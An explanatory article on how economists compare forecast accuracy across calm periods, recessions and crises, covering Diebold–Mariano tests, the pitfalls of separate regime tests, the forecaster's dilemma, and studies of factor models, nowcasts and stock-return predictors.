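# Does the relative accuracy of economic and financial forecasts change in oil shocks and financial crises?

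## How two forecasts are compared, and what it means for their ranking to change

Economists forecast quantities such as output growth, inflation, share returns and the price of oil. Central banks set interest rates partly on these forecasts, finance ministries use them to plan budgets, and investors trade on them. Most of these quantities can be forecast in many ways, from assuming that next quarter will look like this one to using statistical models with hundreds of predictors. Economists usually rank the methods by their average error over many years. This average gives a quiet quarter of 1996 the same weight as the last quarter of 2008, so the top-ranked method may not be the most accurate in a recession, an oil price shock or a financial crisis.

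### Forecasting the past

Researchers test forecasting models on past data, because waiting to see how a model copes with future recessions could take decades. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes the usual procedure. Given T quarters of data, the researcher estimates the model on the first R quarters only and forecasts quarter R + 1, then moves forward one quarter, forecasts R + 2, and continues until the data run out. This produces P = T − R one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Each is an *out-of-sample forecast*, which uses only data from before the period it predicts and can be compared with the known outcome.

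The model's coefficients usually change from one forecast to the next. Under *recursive* estimation, the researcher re-estimates them each quarter on all the data so far. Under *rolling* estimation, the researcher uses only the latest R observations. (There is also a fixed scheme, in which the coefficients are estimated only once.) With a rolling window of forty quarters, a crisis strongly affects the coefficients until it drops out of the sample completely after ten years. With recursive estimation, the crisis stays in the sample, but its influence slowly shrinks as new data are added.

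Researchers must judge when the forecasts should start. Starting earlier gives more forecasts to evaluate but leaves less data for estimating the models beforehand. Clark and McCracken found published work with ratios of forecasts to initial estimation observations (P/R) from 0.05 to 10, and very little theory on which split is best. The split also determines which crises can be used to test the models. If the data begin in 1960 and the forecasts in 1985, the oil shocks of the 1970s are used only to estimate the models.

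Statistical agencies revise their figures. Rossi (2021) notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that the GDP figure for December 2000 that a researcher downloads a year later may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. A strict replay uses the unrevised figures, while a looser one uses today's data, which include information that nobody had when the forecasts were made.

### The loss differential and the Diebold–Mariano test

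Most studies score a forecast by squaring its errors and averaging the squares. This average is the *mean squared forecast error*, or MSFE, and its square root is the RMSFE. Because the errors are squared, a miss of four percentage points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one, so a few quarters with very large errors can decide the comparison.

An MSFE is hard to interpret on its own because some decades are easier to forecast than others. Researchers therefore compare the model with a *benchmark*, a simple forecast that any serious model ought to beat. Common benchmarks are the historical mean, a forecast of no change, and an *autoregression*, which forecasts a series from its own past values. The *relative MSFE* is the model's MSFE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below one means the model was more accurate.

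The same comparison, period by period, is the *loss differential*:

$$d_t = (\text{benchmark's error})_t^2 - (\text{model's error})_t^2$$

It is positive when the model did better. (Some papers subtract the other way round, which is a reliable source of confusion.) Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 to test whether its average is zero, by dividing that average by its standard error:

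$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega / P}}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t d_t$$

The differentials are often correlated, so $\hat\Omega$ has to include the covariances between neighbouring differentials as well as their variance. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters, for example, have three quarters of surprises in common. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

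That last step fails in a very common comparison, between an autoregression and the same model with an oil price added. The larger model *nests* the smaller one, meaning that it becomes the smaller one when the oil coefficient is zero. If oil has no predictive value, the two models make identical errors at the true coefficients, so the differential is zero in every period and has no variance to divide by. Clark and McCracken describe other critical values for this case. They also describe an approach by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, which compares the forecasts as estimated on a window of limited length, including the errors in the coefficients.

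A model can have a lower MSFE than its benchmark even if it is less accurate in most quarters. Suppose the model's squared error is 0.1 higher than the benchmark's in each of 90 calm quarters and 2.0 lower in each of 10 quarters of stress. The differentials (benchmark minus model) add up to −9 + 20 = 11, so their mean over the 100 quarters is +0.11 and the model has the lower MSFE. A forecaster who wants to minimize squared error and can't tell which kind of quarter is coming should use the model, but one who knows that the next quarter will be calm should use the benchmark.

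If the ten stress quarters were scattered at random, the standard error would be 0.063 and DM would be 1.75, a little short of significance. But crisis quarters cluster together. If the ten quarters are consecutive and the standard error allows for correlation up to three quarters apart (with the usual declining weights), DM falls to about 0.9.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, explain why the test rejects too rarely when the expected differential changes over time. The usual formula for $\hat\Omega$ measures deviations from the overall average, so it includes that movement as noise and makes the standard error too large. In one of their simulations, two forecasts were equally accurate on average over 150 periods, but the expected differential moved from −0.5 to +0.5 during that time. The test rejected equal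 accuracy 0.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It also becomes less likely to detect real differences in average accuracy.

Their remedy is a modified test that measures deviations from a local average. This can change the result. For UK house prices one quarter ahead, the standard test found no significant difference in absolute errors between an autoregression and a model based on rents (p = 0.21), while the modified test found the autoregression significantly more accurate (p = 0.036). Neither test found a significant difference in squared errors for the same forecasts.

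The DM statistic can be insignificant when two forecasts are equally accurate in every period, but also when each is much more accurate than the other in some periods.

### Three claims about a crisis

"Forecast accuracy changed in the crisis" can mean that everyone's errors grew, that the gap between two forecasts changed, or that their order reversed. People slide between these constantly. Some invented MSFEs show how far apart they are:

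| Claim | Calm: benchmark, model | Crisis: benchmark, model | Relative MSFE, calm and crisis | Mean loss differential, calm and crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors grow for both | 1.0, 0.9 | 16.0, 14.4 | 0.90, 0.90 | +0.1, +1.6 |
| The gap widens | 1.0, 0.9 | 16.0, 9.6 | 0.90, 0.60 | +0.1, +6.4 |
| The order reverses | 1.0, 0.9 | 16.0, 19.2 | 0.90, 1.20 | +0.1, −3.2 |

Growth in forecast errors is the easiest change to establish, because it only requires comparing each forecast's MSFE during the crisis with its MSFE at other times. Rossi plots three-quarter-ahead forecasts of US output growth from the Federal Reserve's staff and from a survey of professional forecasters. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, and both badly underestimated the fall that followed. These shared errors show that the period was hard to forecast, but they give no reason to prefer one source to the other.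 The relative accuracy of the two sources may also have changed, since the survey underestimated the slump by more than the Federal Reserve did, and the Federal Reserve then overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did. However, this evidence is limited to one episode and comes from reading a chart.

The loss differential between two forecasts can change even when their relative MSFE does not. In the first row of the table, both sets of errors become four times as large, so the loss differential grows sixteenfold while the relative MSFE stays at 0.90. Anyone who tests the differential alone will find that relative performance changed. The absolute gap did grow, but the model's MSFE is still 10% lower than its rival's. After any such finding, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, recommend computing each model's MSFE in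 each regime, along with the ratios. (A *regime* is a set of periods that share an economic condition, such as recession or tight credit.) This is not a formal test, as they say themselves, but it distinguishes a model that improved from one that deteriorated less than its rival.

The accuracy gap between two forecasts can also change a lot even when their expected ranking cannot reverse. In one of Rossi's examples, a predictor always affects the target in the same way, and one forecaster knows the exact coefficient while the other uses a plain average. The first forecaster's expected advantage grows whenever the predictor varies more, but it never turns negative.

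A reversal is a claim about signs, so the choice between ratio and difference doesn't matter. It does need more evidence than the other two claims, because the model has to be worse in one regime and better in the other. A simple regression keeps the requirements apart. Let $S_t$ be 1 in a stress period and 0 otherwise, and write

$$d_t = a + b\,S_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is noise. Then a is the mean differential in calm periods and a + b the mean in stress periods. For the gap to have changed, b must differ from zero. For a reversal, a and a + b must have opposite signs, and the data must be able to support both signs. In the 90/10 example a is −0.1 and b is 2.1. "The model beats the benchmark in recessions and ties with it in expansions" is a statement about b, and it falls short of a reversal.

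### Two separate tests are no test of the difference

In many comparisons, researchers skip the regression and run one Diebold–Mariano test on expansions and another on recessions. When only one test is significant, they conclude that the model works only in that phase, but the two results don't justify that conclusion.

Suppose the mean differential in expansions is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05. The ratio is 3, which is highly significant. In recessions the mean is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, so the ratio is 1.5, which is insignificant. In separate tests, the model's advantage is significant only in expansions, even though the estimated advantage is twice as large in recessions. The recession estimate is imprecise because there are few recession quarters. The difference between the two means is 0.15, and its standard error (treating the two estimates as independent) is √(0.05²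 + 0.20²), or about 0.21. The ratio is 0.7, so these data don't show that the model's advantage differs between the regimes.

Statisticians have long complained about this. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern stated the problem in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It also arises when the p-values are far from the 5% threshold. A post on Gelman's blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares a result with p = 0.005, which most people call very strong, with one with p = 0.2, which most people ignore. The two results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from equally precise experiments, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

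Separate tests in two regimes can give a split verdict, with one result significant and the other not, even when a forecast's true advantage is the same in both. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, a paper on clinical trials, calculates how often this happens when the two tests have the same *power*, meaning the same chance P of detecting the effect. Exactly one test is significant with probability 2P(1 − P), which is one half when P is 50%. The problem is worse for expansions and recessions because the power is so unequal. With 90% power in the long regime and 20% in the short one, an identical true advantage produces a split verdict 74% of the time. Researchers in other fields also rely on separate tests. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles with such a claim in the title and found that 111 based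 it on separate tests for males and females.

Testing b itself solves the problem. More elaborate tests exist for researchers who do not know when the ranking changed or which threshold separates the regimes.

### Which periods count as a crisis

Researchers define regimes in roughly three ways. Some use official recession dates, which in the United States come from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some set a threshold for a *state variable*, an observed series such as output growth or an index of credit conditions, and assign each period to a regime by whether the series is above or below the threshold. Odendahl and colleagues use both of these. Others choose a specific event, such as the 1973 oil embargo or the crisis of 2007–2009.

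An advantage of official dates is that the forecaster didn't pick them. A threshold gives a rule that anyone can apply to new data, but somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a researcher who tries twenty may find one that reverses the ranking by chance. A test that searches over thresholds therefore needs higher critical values to account for the search. Named events match how people talk about crises, but there are few of them, and researchers choose them knowing what happened.

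For all of these, a more important distinction is whether a forecaster could recognise the regime when making the forecast or only later. The National Bureau announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A finding that some model is more accurate in officially dated recessions can therefore be true but of no use to a forecaster in the spring of 2008. A forecaster can use a regime defined by last quarter's credit spread, because that spread is already known. A year-ahead forecast made in a boom may also be for a quarter that turns out to be in recession, so studies should say whether they sort forecasts by the date they were made or the date they are for.

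In the 90/10 example, always using the model gains 0.11 per quarter over the benchmark. Switching perfectly, with the benchmark in calm quarters and the model in stress, gains 0.20. But a forecaster who recognises only five of the ten stress quarters gains 0.10, even with no false alarms, which is slightly worse than always using the model. So even when the ranking really does reverse, trying to switch between forecasts can give worse results than using one throughout.

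Sorting by hindsight has a more serious problem when the regime depends on the outcome being forecast, because it can make the less accurate forecaster look better. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance one third, and pure noise, with variance two thirds. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it as the forecast. The "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5. Over all the cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

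Outcomes in that top group average about 2.06, mostly because the unforeseeable noise happened to be large and positive. The perfect forecasts for those cases average only about 0.69, and the extremist's average about 3.19, which is slightly closer to the average outcome. The extremist's skill was the same in both comparisons, so the ranking reversed only because of how the cases were selected.

This problem is serious in economics because Lerch and colleagues find that it disappears when the predictable part of a series is large enough, and in economic series it seldom is. Recession dates depend heavily on falling output, so a forecaster who is always pessimistic about output will look good in recessions, just as an oil forecaster who always expects a spike will look good in the months of a spike. The safe procedure is to sort occasions by something known beforehand, either a state variable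 observed when the forecast was made or the forecast itself. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends using the forecast, which means gathering the occasions when a slump was forecast and seeing what followed on average. For forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, some scoring rules also emphasize extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

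### Why a ranking might really change

None of this means that real reversals are implausible. Odendahl and colleagues give two small models in which they arise naturally.

In one, a common component that nobody observes directly (the business cycle, if you like) drives both the target and a predictor, and the predictor also contains noise of its own. The benchmark forecasts a constant. The model adds the predictor multiplied by ρ, the share of the common component that persists into the next period. Write V for the variance of the common component and N for the variance of the predictor's noise. The expected loss differential works out as

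$$\rho^2\,(V - N)$$

With ρ = 0.8 and N = 1, a calm period with V = 0.5 gives −0.32, and a turbulent one with V = 3 gives +1.28. The ranking reverses without any change in the coefficients, because larger shocks make the predictor carry more signal than noise. This happens partly because the model's forecast isn't adjusted for noise in the predictor. A forecaster who knew V and N could reduce the predictor's weight accordingly and would never do worse than the constant on average.

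In the other model, the predictor matters in only one regime. Credit conditions, for example, might affect output when banks are short of capital and hardly at all otherwise. Suppose the larger model always uses the predictor, with the coefficient β that is right for the regime where it matters. Its expected squared error is then lower than the smaller model's by β²σ² in that regime and higher by β²σ² in the other, where σ² is the predictor's variance. If each regime covers half the sample, the mean differential is zero. If the predictor matters in only a tenth of the periods, the mean is −0.8β²σ², and anyone who ranks by average error will reject the larger model even though it was more accurate in that tenth.

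Both calculations assume that the forecasters know their coefficients. In practice they have to estimate them, and every extra coefficient adds some error. In the second model this added error is the same in both regimes. If it exceeds β²σ², the larger model is less accurate in both regimes, and only the size of the gap changes between them, whereas the ranking would have reversed with known coefficients.

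## US recessions: factor models against simple benchmarks

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared an AR(2), an autoregression with two lags, with twelve other methods of forecasting US output growth over roughly two decades from 1992. The other methods included vector autoregressions (which forecast several series jointly from the past of all of them), a structural model of the kind central banks build, and the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. They used only data available at the time of each forecast, and scored recessions and expansions separately, so the rankings in the two can be compared.

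In expansions the simple autoregressions were the most accurate. In recessions most methods did badly, and the most accurate was an autoregression with extra predictors from a *dynamic factor model with Markov switching*. Such a model condenses several series into a common component, and Chauvet and Potter's version uses four monthly series that the National Bureau consults when it dates recessions. In the model, the economy switches at random between growth and contraction, and the model gives a running estimate of the probability of each. The Blue Chip survey was nearly as accurate, but the switching model was better on the timing and depth of the fall.

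The size of this lead appears in Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*. In recessions the switching model's RMSFE was 0.575 times the AR(2)'s one quarter ahead and 0.583 times two quarters ahead. (Most studies of recessions give ratios of RMSFEs. Squaring 0.575 gives a relative MSFE of 0.33, so the switching model cut the average squared error by two thirds.)

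Garciga and Knotek then repeated the design for 1992–2016 and found a similar lead with a much simpler method. Their simplest rule uses the latest published growth rate of consumer spending, unchanged, as the forecast of GDP growth. In recessions, its RMSFE one quarter ahead was 0.585 times the AR(2)'s, almost the same ratio as the switching model's. Two quarters ahead its lead was smaller, with a ratio of 0.760. The rule has no coefficients to estimate, so a big lead over an AR(2) in a recession may be due more to the AR(2)'s weakness than to the winning model's sophistication. The evidence is also thin, because only 11 of the 100 quarters fall in recessions and there were just two recessions, in 2001 and in 2007–2009. Most of the gains that were statistically significant in the Diebold–Mariano tests were other, smaller ones.

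### A factor model on 216 series

*Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) extended the comparison from one series to 216. The series cover most of the US economy, including industrial production, hours worked, house building, prices, interest rates and exchange rates. A journal version followed in 2021 as *State‐dependent evaluation of predictive ability*.

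A *factor model* lets a forecaster draw on a hundred predictors without estimating a hundred coefficients. Employment, orders, production and sales tend to rise and fall together, so a few weighted sums can hold much of what they have in common. Siliverstovs and Wochner take 102 detailed series, put them on a common scale and compute their *principal components*. The first component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much as possible of the movement in all 102 series. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first five are the factors, $F_1$ to $F_5$. The model for a series Y, h quarters ahead, is then an ordinary regression:

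$$Y_{t+h} = c + \sum_{p=0}^{3}\phi_p\,Y_{t-p} + \sum_{r=1}^{5}\psi_r\,F_{r,t} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The benchmark is an AR(4), which is the same equation without the factors. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the five extra terms.

Siliverstovs and Wochner use data starting in 1960 and estimate their models recursively. Their forecasts run from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2018 and are only "quasi" real-time, because they use revised figures. They also replace extreme observations, fewer than 0.25% of the total, with the median of the previous five values, and some of these observations are probably from crisis quarters. They take recession dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research. For year-ahead forecasts, they extend each recession by three quarters, because growth over a year stays low for a while after a recession ends.

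| Horizon and sample | Series on which the factor model is more accurate | Relative RMSFE: 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Series passing the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, all | 49.5% | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.107 | 44.0% |
| One quarter, expansions | 38.9% | 0.925 | 1.009 | 1.165 | 28.7% |
| One quarter, recessions | 62.0% | 0.587 | 0.953 | 1.183 | 38.0% |
| Four quarters, all | 47.7% | 0.840 | 1.006 | 1.186 | 42.6% |
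| Four quarters, expansions | 24.5% | 0.898 | 1.065 | 1.396 | 20.4% |
| Four quarters, recessions | 69.4% | 0.674 | 0.913 | 1.194 | 48.1% |

Over the full sample, the factor model and the simple benchmark appear about equally accurate. One quarter ahead, however, the factor model is more accurate for 39% of the series in expansions and 62% in recessions. Four quarters ahead, the shares are 25% and 69%. The gain in recessions is modest for the typical series, with a root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) about 5% lower than the benchmark's one quarter ahead. For the 5% of series where the factor model improves most on the benchmark, its RMSFE is at least 41% lower in recessions, compared with at least 7.5% lower in expansions.

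For GDP one quarter ahead, the factor model's RMSFE relative to the AR(4) was 1.166 in expansions, 0.768 in recessions and 1.018 overall. Four quarters ahead, the figures were 1.230, 0.756 and 0.911, so the model was more accurate overall even though it was less accurate in expansions, which made up most quarters. Not all variables followed this pattern. For the unemployment rate one quarter ahead, the factor model was more accurate in both expansions (0.964) and recessions (0.507). For consumer prices, it tied with the AR(4) in expansions and was much less accurate in recessions (1.338). It also did poorly on exchange rates in both phases.

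### What the tests establish

One quarter ahead, the factor model's gains were larger in recessions than over the full sample, but it passed a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level for fewer series. In recessions, it had lower errors for 62% of the series but passed for only 38%. Two of the robustness tables give 35.2% instead of 38% for what should be the same calculation. Over the full sample, it had lower errors for just under half of the series and passed for 44%. The test has less power in recessions because there are few recession quarters and the errors in them are large and erratic.

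The test is also easy to pass. The AR(4) is nested in the factor model, so Siliverstovs and Wochner use special critical values. If the factors were useless, estimating their coefficients would make the larger model slightly less accurate, so even a small lead is evidence that the factors contain some information. The 5% critical value is about 0.31, against 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. The test is even easier to pass with rolling estimation. In expansions, the factor model had lower errors for 44.9% of the series one quarter ahead but passed for 45.8%, so it must have passed for a few series on which it was less accurate. In recessions, it passed for only 28.2% in the same exercise, despite lower errors for 56%, so counting only the significant results would suggest that factors help more often in expansions.

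For about 45% of the series, the factor model had smaller estimated errors than the AR(4) in recessions and larger ones in expansions. The tests can't confirm these reversals, because each is a one-sided test of whether the factor model is more accurate. Siliverstovs and Wochner compare the results of separate tests for recessions and expansions, but do not test the difference between the two phases.

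The sample also has only three recessions, in 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–2009, which account for 14 of its 134 quarters. Testing 216 series doesn't make up for this, because 44 of them cover employment and unemployment, 46 cover prices, and many of these moved together in the same few quarters. Siliverstovs and Wochner acknowledge the shortage and rerun the exercise with forecasts starting in 1980, which adds two recessions. One quarter ahead, the factor model is then more accurate for 71% of the series in recessions and 46% in expansions. The pattern is the same, but the largest gains are smaller, with the 5th percentile in recessions rising from 0.587 to 0.711.

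The difference between expansions and recessions also depends on the number of factors. Four quarters ahead, the median relative RMSFE is 1.065 in expansions and 0.913 in recessions with five factors, compared with 1.019 and 0.994 with one. The four additional factors thus increase errors in expansions and reduce them in recessions, as one would expect if estimating their coefficients adds about the same error in every quarter but the factors contain useful information mainly in recessions.

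### Monthly data and the delay in GDP figures

Timing is probably part of the explanation. An autoregression can reflect a slump only once it shows up in the published figures for the series being forecast, and GDP figures arrive late. Factor models can also use monthly data on employment, orders and retail sales, which arrive sooner.

*Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2019) shows this happening step by step. It compares nowcasts (forecasts of the current quarter) from Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino's model, which uses twelve monthly indicators, with those from an AR(2). The nowcasts cover 1985–2011 and use the data available at the time. The sample has 93 expansion quarters and 14 recession quarters, from the same three recessions. Each quarter has four forecast dates, from the first week of the quarter to the first week after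 it ends.

| Relative RMSFE of the twelve-indicator model | First week of the quarter | First week after the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Expansions | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Recessions | 0.86 | 0.42 |

As the monthly figures come in, the indicator model becomes much more accurate than the AR(2) in recessions but barely more accurate in expansions. By the last date, the indicator model's RMSFE was about the same in both phases (1.56 percentage points in recessions and 1.63 in expansions), so the gap in recessions came from the AR(2)'s RMSFE rising to 3.72, from 1.69 in expansions. Multiplying the difference in MSFE in each phase by its number of quarters shows that the 14 recession quarters, 13% of the sample, account for about 90% of the total reduction in squared errors.

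Garciga and Knotek also tested forecasts based on gross domestic income, which measures the same output as GDP from the income side but is first published later. In the middle of a quarter, forecasts from this older income data sometimes beat the AR(2) in expansions, when growth is steady and old data do little harm, but they missed turning points. At dates when income and GDP data ran to the same quarter, income-based forecasts beat the AR(2) widely in recessions.

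Results for the euro area are similar. Carstensen, Wohlrabe and Ziegler (2010), in *Predictive Ability of Business Cycle Indicators under Test*, compared seven published indicators with autoregressions for forecasting industrial production from 2000 to mid-2009. One month ahead, every indicator beat the autoregressions in both booms and recessions. Six months ahead, an AR(1) ranked fifth of nine methods in booms and last in recessions, while the ZEW index, a survey of financial experts, ranked seventh in booms and second in recessions. The OECD's leading indicator ranked first in both. Twelve months ahead, the AR(1) was the most accurate method in booms, and only one indicator beat it in recessions.

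### Forecasts that involve judgment

Forecasts made by people can follow the same pattern. In Garciga and Knotek's sample, the median professional forecaster predicted the next quarter more accurately than the AR(2) model in recessions and less accurately in expansions. For the current quarter, the median forecaster was more accurate in both.

The best-known comparison of two sets of judgmental forecasts is between those of the Federal Reserve's staff and those of private forecasters. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the staff's forecasts of output and inflation, which go into a briefing document called the Greenbook, had been more accurate up to 1991. Kishor (2010), in *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, found that the staff's advantage in forecasting real activity came from recessions. When Kishor excluded recessions from the years before 1992,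 the advantage disappeared, and in some cases the private forecasters did better. Kishor found no systematic effect of recessions on the inflation forecasts.

### The forecaster's dilemma

All these comparisons select periods by how the economy turned out, so they can favour a forecaster who exaggerates. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. They list press coverage after the financial crisis that celebrated economists who had foreseen it, including a *New York Times* article headed "Dr. Doom".

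Suppose growth is 2% with probability 0.9 and −2% with probability 0.1, and nobody can tell which is coming. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 1.6. Its MSFE is

$$0.9 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 3.6^2 = 1.44$$

A constant forecast of −2 is exactly right in every recession, while a forecast of the mean has a squared error of 12.96. But the constant forecast's overall MSFE is 0.9 × 4² = 14.4, ten times that of the forecast of the mean. With enough data, this reversal in relative accuracy would be highly significant in any test that splits the sample by recession dates. The reversal would be real, but nobody could use it because nobody could know when to switch to the −2 forecast.

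In the same example, the forecaster who predicts the mean is too optimistic by 3.6 points in every recession. *US: The Sobering Record of Real GDP Forecasts during Recessions* (BNP Paribas, 2022) reports that professional forecasters made larger errors in US recessions since 1968 than at other times, and that their forecasts in those recessions were mostly too optimistic. The example helps to interpret this finding, because sensible forecasters will usually look too optimistic in periods selected for being bad.

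Grouping the quarters by something known beforehand removes the pessimist's advantage. In the example, every quarter looks the same in advance, so the pessimist does worse in any large group chosen this way.

Another remedy is to ask for probabilities and use a *weighted scoring rule*. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome doesn't work, because it rewards forecasters for misreporting. Lerch and colleagues explain that if the true density of outcomes is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the best score goes to a forecaster who reports a density proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than g(y). Carstensen and colleagues weight errors in this way. Their recession weight is one minus the share of outcomes below the one that occurred, so it is near one for the worst months and near zero for the best. If growth is normally distributed and the forecaster knows only its distribution,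 the forecast that minimizes this weighted error is 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. Some of the indicators that rank highly in euro-area recessions may therefore do so because their forecasts are pessimistic.

A proper version attaches the weight to a threshold z instead. With F(z) as the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, the threshold-weighted score is

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

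where the indicator is 1 if the outcome y was in fact z or lower, and 0 otherwise. Setting w(z) high for low values of z puts the emphasis on slumps, but every quarter still counts, including those in which a predicted slump never came. In the example, take the single threshold of zero growth. A forecaster who always gives a 10% chance of negative growth has an average score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The pessimist, who always gives 100%, scores 0.9, and lower is better. In Lerch and colleagues' own simulation, a score of this kind restored the right order, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. Weighting did not generally give tests more power, however.

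Few of the recession studies can use this remedy, because most of them score single-number forecasts. Siliverstovs evaluated whole probability distributions, and one result looks like a case of the dilemma, in which a forecast that always exaggerates uncertainty looks good when something extreme happens. Allowing the size of shocks to vary over time improved the indicator model's distributions in expansions but worsened them in recessions for forecasts made early in the quarter. With constant volatility, the distributions were too wide in normal times, and the extra width happened to cover the collapse at the end of 2008.

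### How far the objection reaches

Least squares fits a factor model's coefficients to good and bad quarters together, so nothing in the method pushes its forecasts down in general. If the model did forecast too many slumps, it would be less accurate in expansions. Pessimism therefore can't explain why it was more accurate than the benchmark in both recessions and expansions for unemployment and investment one quarter ahead, or why the twelve-indicator model was also more accurate in both for GDP by the end of the quarter.

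But selecting bad quarters can distort a comparison even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose the benchmark's errors are normally distributed with variance 1. The factors predict 5% of that variance, equally well in every quarter, and estimating their coefficients adds 0.05 to the factor model's MSFE. The gain and the cost cancel, so the relative MSFE over all quarters is exactly 1. Now label as recessions the tenth of quarters in which the outcome fell furthest below the benchmark's forecast:

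| | "Recessions" | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's MSFE | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Factor model's MSFE | 3.03 | 0.77 |
| Relative RMSFE | 0.97 | 1.02 |

When an outcome is far below the benchmark's forecast, the part of the error that the factors could predict was probably negative too, so a factor model removes some of a large error. In an ordinary quarter there is little predictable error to remove, but the factor model still has estimation error. The factor model therefore beats the benchmark in recessions and loses to it in ordinary quarters, even though the factors are equally informative in both.

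Siliverstovs and Wochner's medians one quarter ahead are fairly close to these figures, at 0.95 in recessions and 1.01 in expansions. The results for the typical series are therefore weak evidence that factors become more informative in recessions. The calculation probably overstates the effect for many series, because recession dates don't coincide with the worst quarters for an exchange rate or a price index.

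The largest gains are harder to explain this way. For the unemployment rate, the factor model's relative RMSFE was 0.837 over all quarters. If its information were equally good throughout and no accuracy were lost in estimation, the same arithmetic would give about 0.75 in recessions, but the actual figure was 0.507. For the GDP nowcasts, the RMSFE was 22% lower overall, which implies a reduction of about a third in recessions, but Siliverstovs found 58%. Accuracy lost in estimation, and errors with fatter tails than the normal distribution, would explain part of these gaps. The rest suggests that current data on the wider economy are more useful in recessions, at least for forecasting the series most closely tied to the business cycle.

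Whether a forecaster could have benefited from this depends on the series and the horizon. The nowcasting model could be used all the time, because by the end of the quarter it was at least as accurate as the AR(2) in expansions too. For GDP one quarter ahead, the factor model lost slightly more accuracy in expansions than it gained in recessions, so it would have helped only a forecaster who could recognize a recession early. Garciga and Knotek suggest using a real-time recession indicator to switch between methods. None of these studies sorts its quarters by such an indicator, so they don't show whether switching would have worked.

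## US stock returns when growth is weak: the term spread and the tests for a changing ranking

Stock returns are harder to forecast than output. Researchers usually forecast the *equity premium*, the return on shares minus the return on short-term government bills, by regressing it on a variable known a month earlier, such as the dividend–price ratio, inflation or the *term spread*. The term spread is the yield on long-term government bonds minus the yield on bills, and it has often turned negative before recessions. Researchers compare these forecasts with a benchmark, the historical mean of the premium.

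In 2008 Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the best-known predictors out of sample and found that most could not reliably beat that benchmark. According to Rossi, many of the models had done well in earlier data, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, but poorly since then. The price of oil also helped to predict share prices in the 1970s but not afterwards.

Later studies looked at bad times separately and got better results. For example, Christopher Neely and colleagues reported in 2014 that the term spread beat the historical mean in officially dated recessions. If so, the predictor works in bad times despite its poor average record. But these studies relied on recession dates or on cut-offs the researchers chose themselves, and most ran a separate test in each phase.

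Allan Timmermann argued in 2008 that a forecasting method's success is likely to be short-lived, because forecasters adopt whatever method works and their trading then removes the pattern it exploited. A method could therefore do well for a few years and still be less accurate than the historical mean over several decades. A lucky streak looks much the same in old data, so econometricians have developed formal tests of whether the ranking of methods changes over time.

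### Whether anything known today predicts the differential

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask whether a forecaster could have known in advance which of two forecasts would be more accurate. Under their null hypothesis, nobody could:

$$E[\,d_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here d is the loss differential. If the null holds, no variable known at time t has any correlation with the next differential. (Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann have questioned whether two forecasts can ever meet this condition exactly.)

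To test it, the researcher chooses a short list of variables, $h_t$, which usually includes a constant. Multiplying each variable by the next differential and averaging over the n forecasts gives a vector $\bar Z$, which should be close to zero. The test statistic is

$$T = n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar Z$$

where $\hat\Omega$ estimates the variance of $h_t d_{t+1}$. For forecasts one period ahead, the null implies that successive terms are uncorrelated, so $\hat\Omega$ needs no covariances between periods. In large samples T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With a constant alone, the test asks only about average accuracy and the 5% critical value is 3.84. With a constant and one state variable, it is 5.99.

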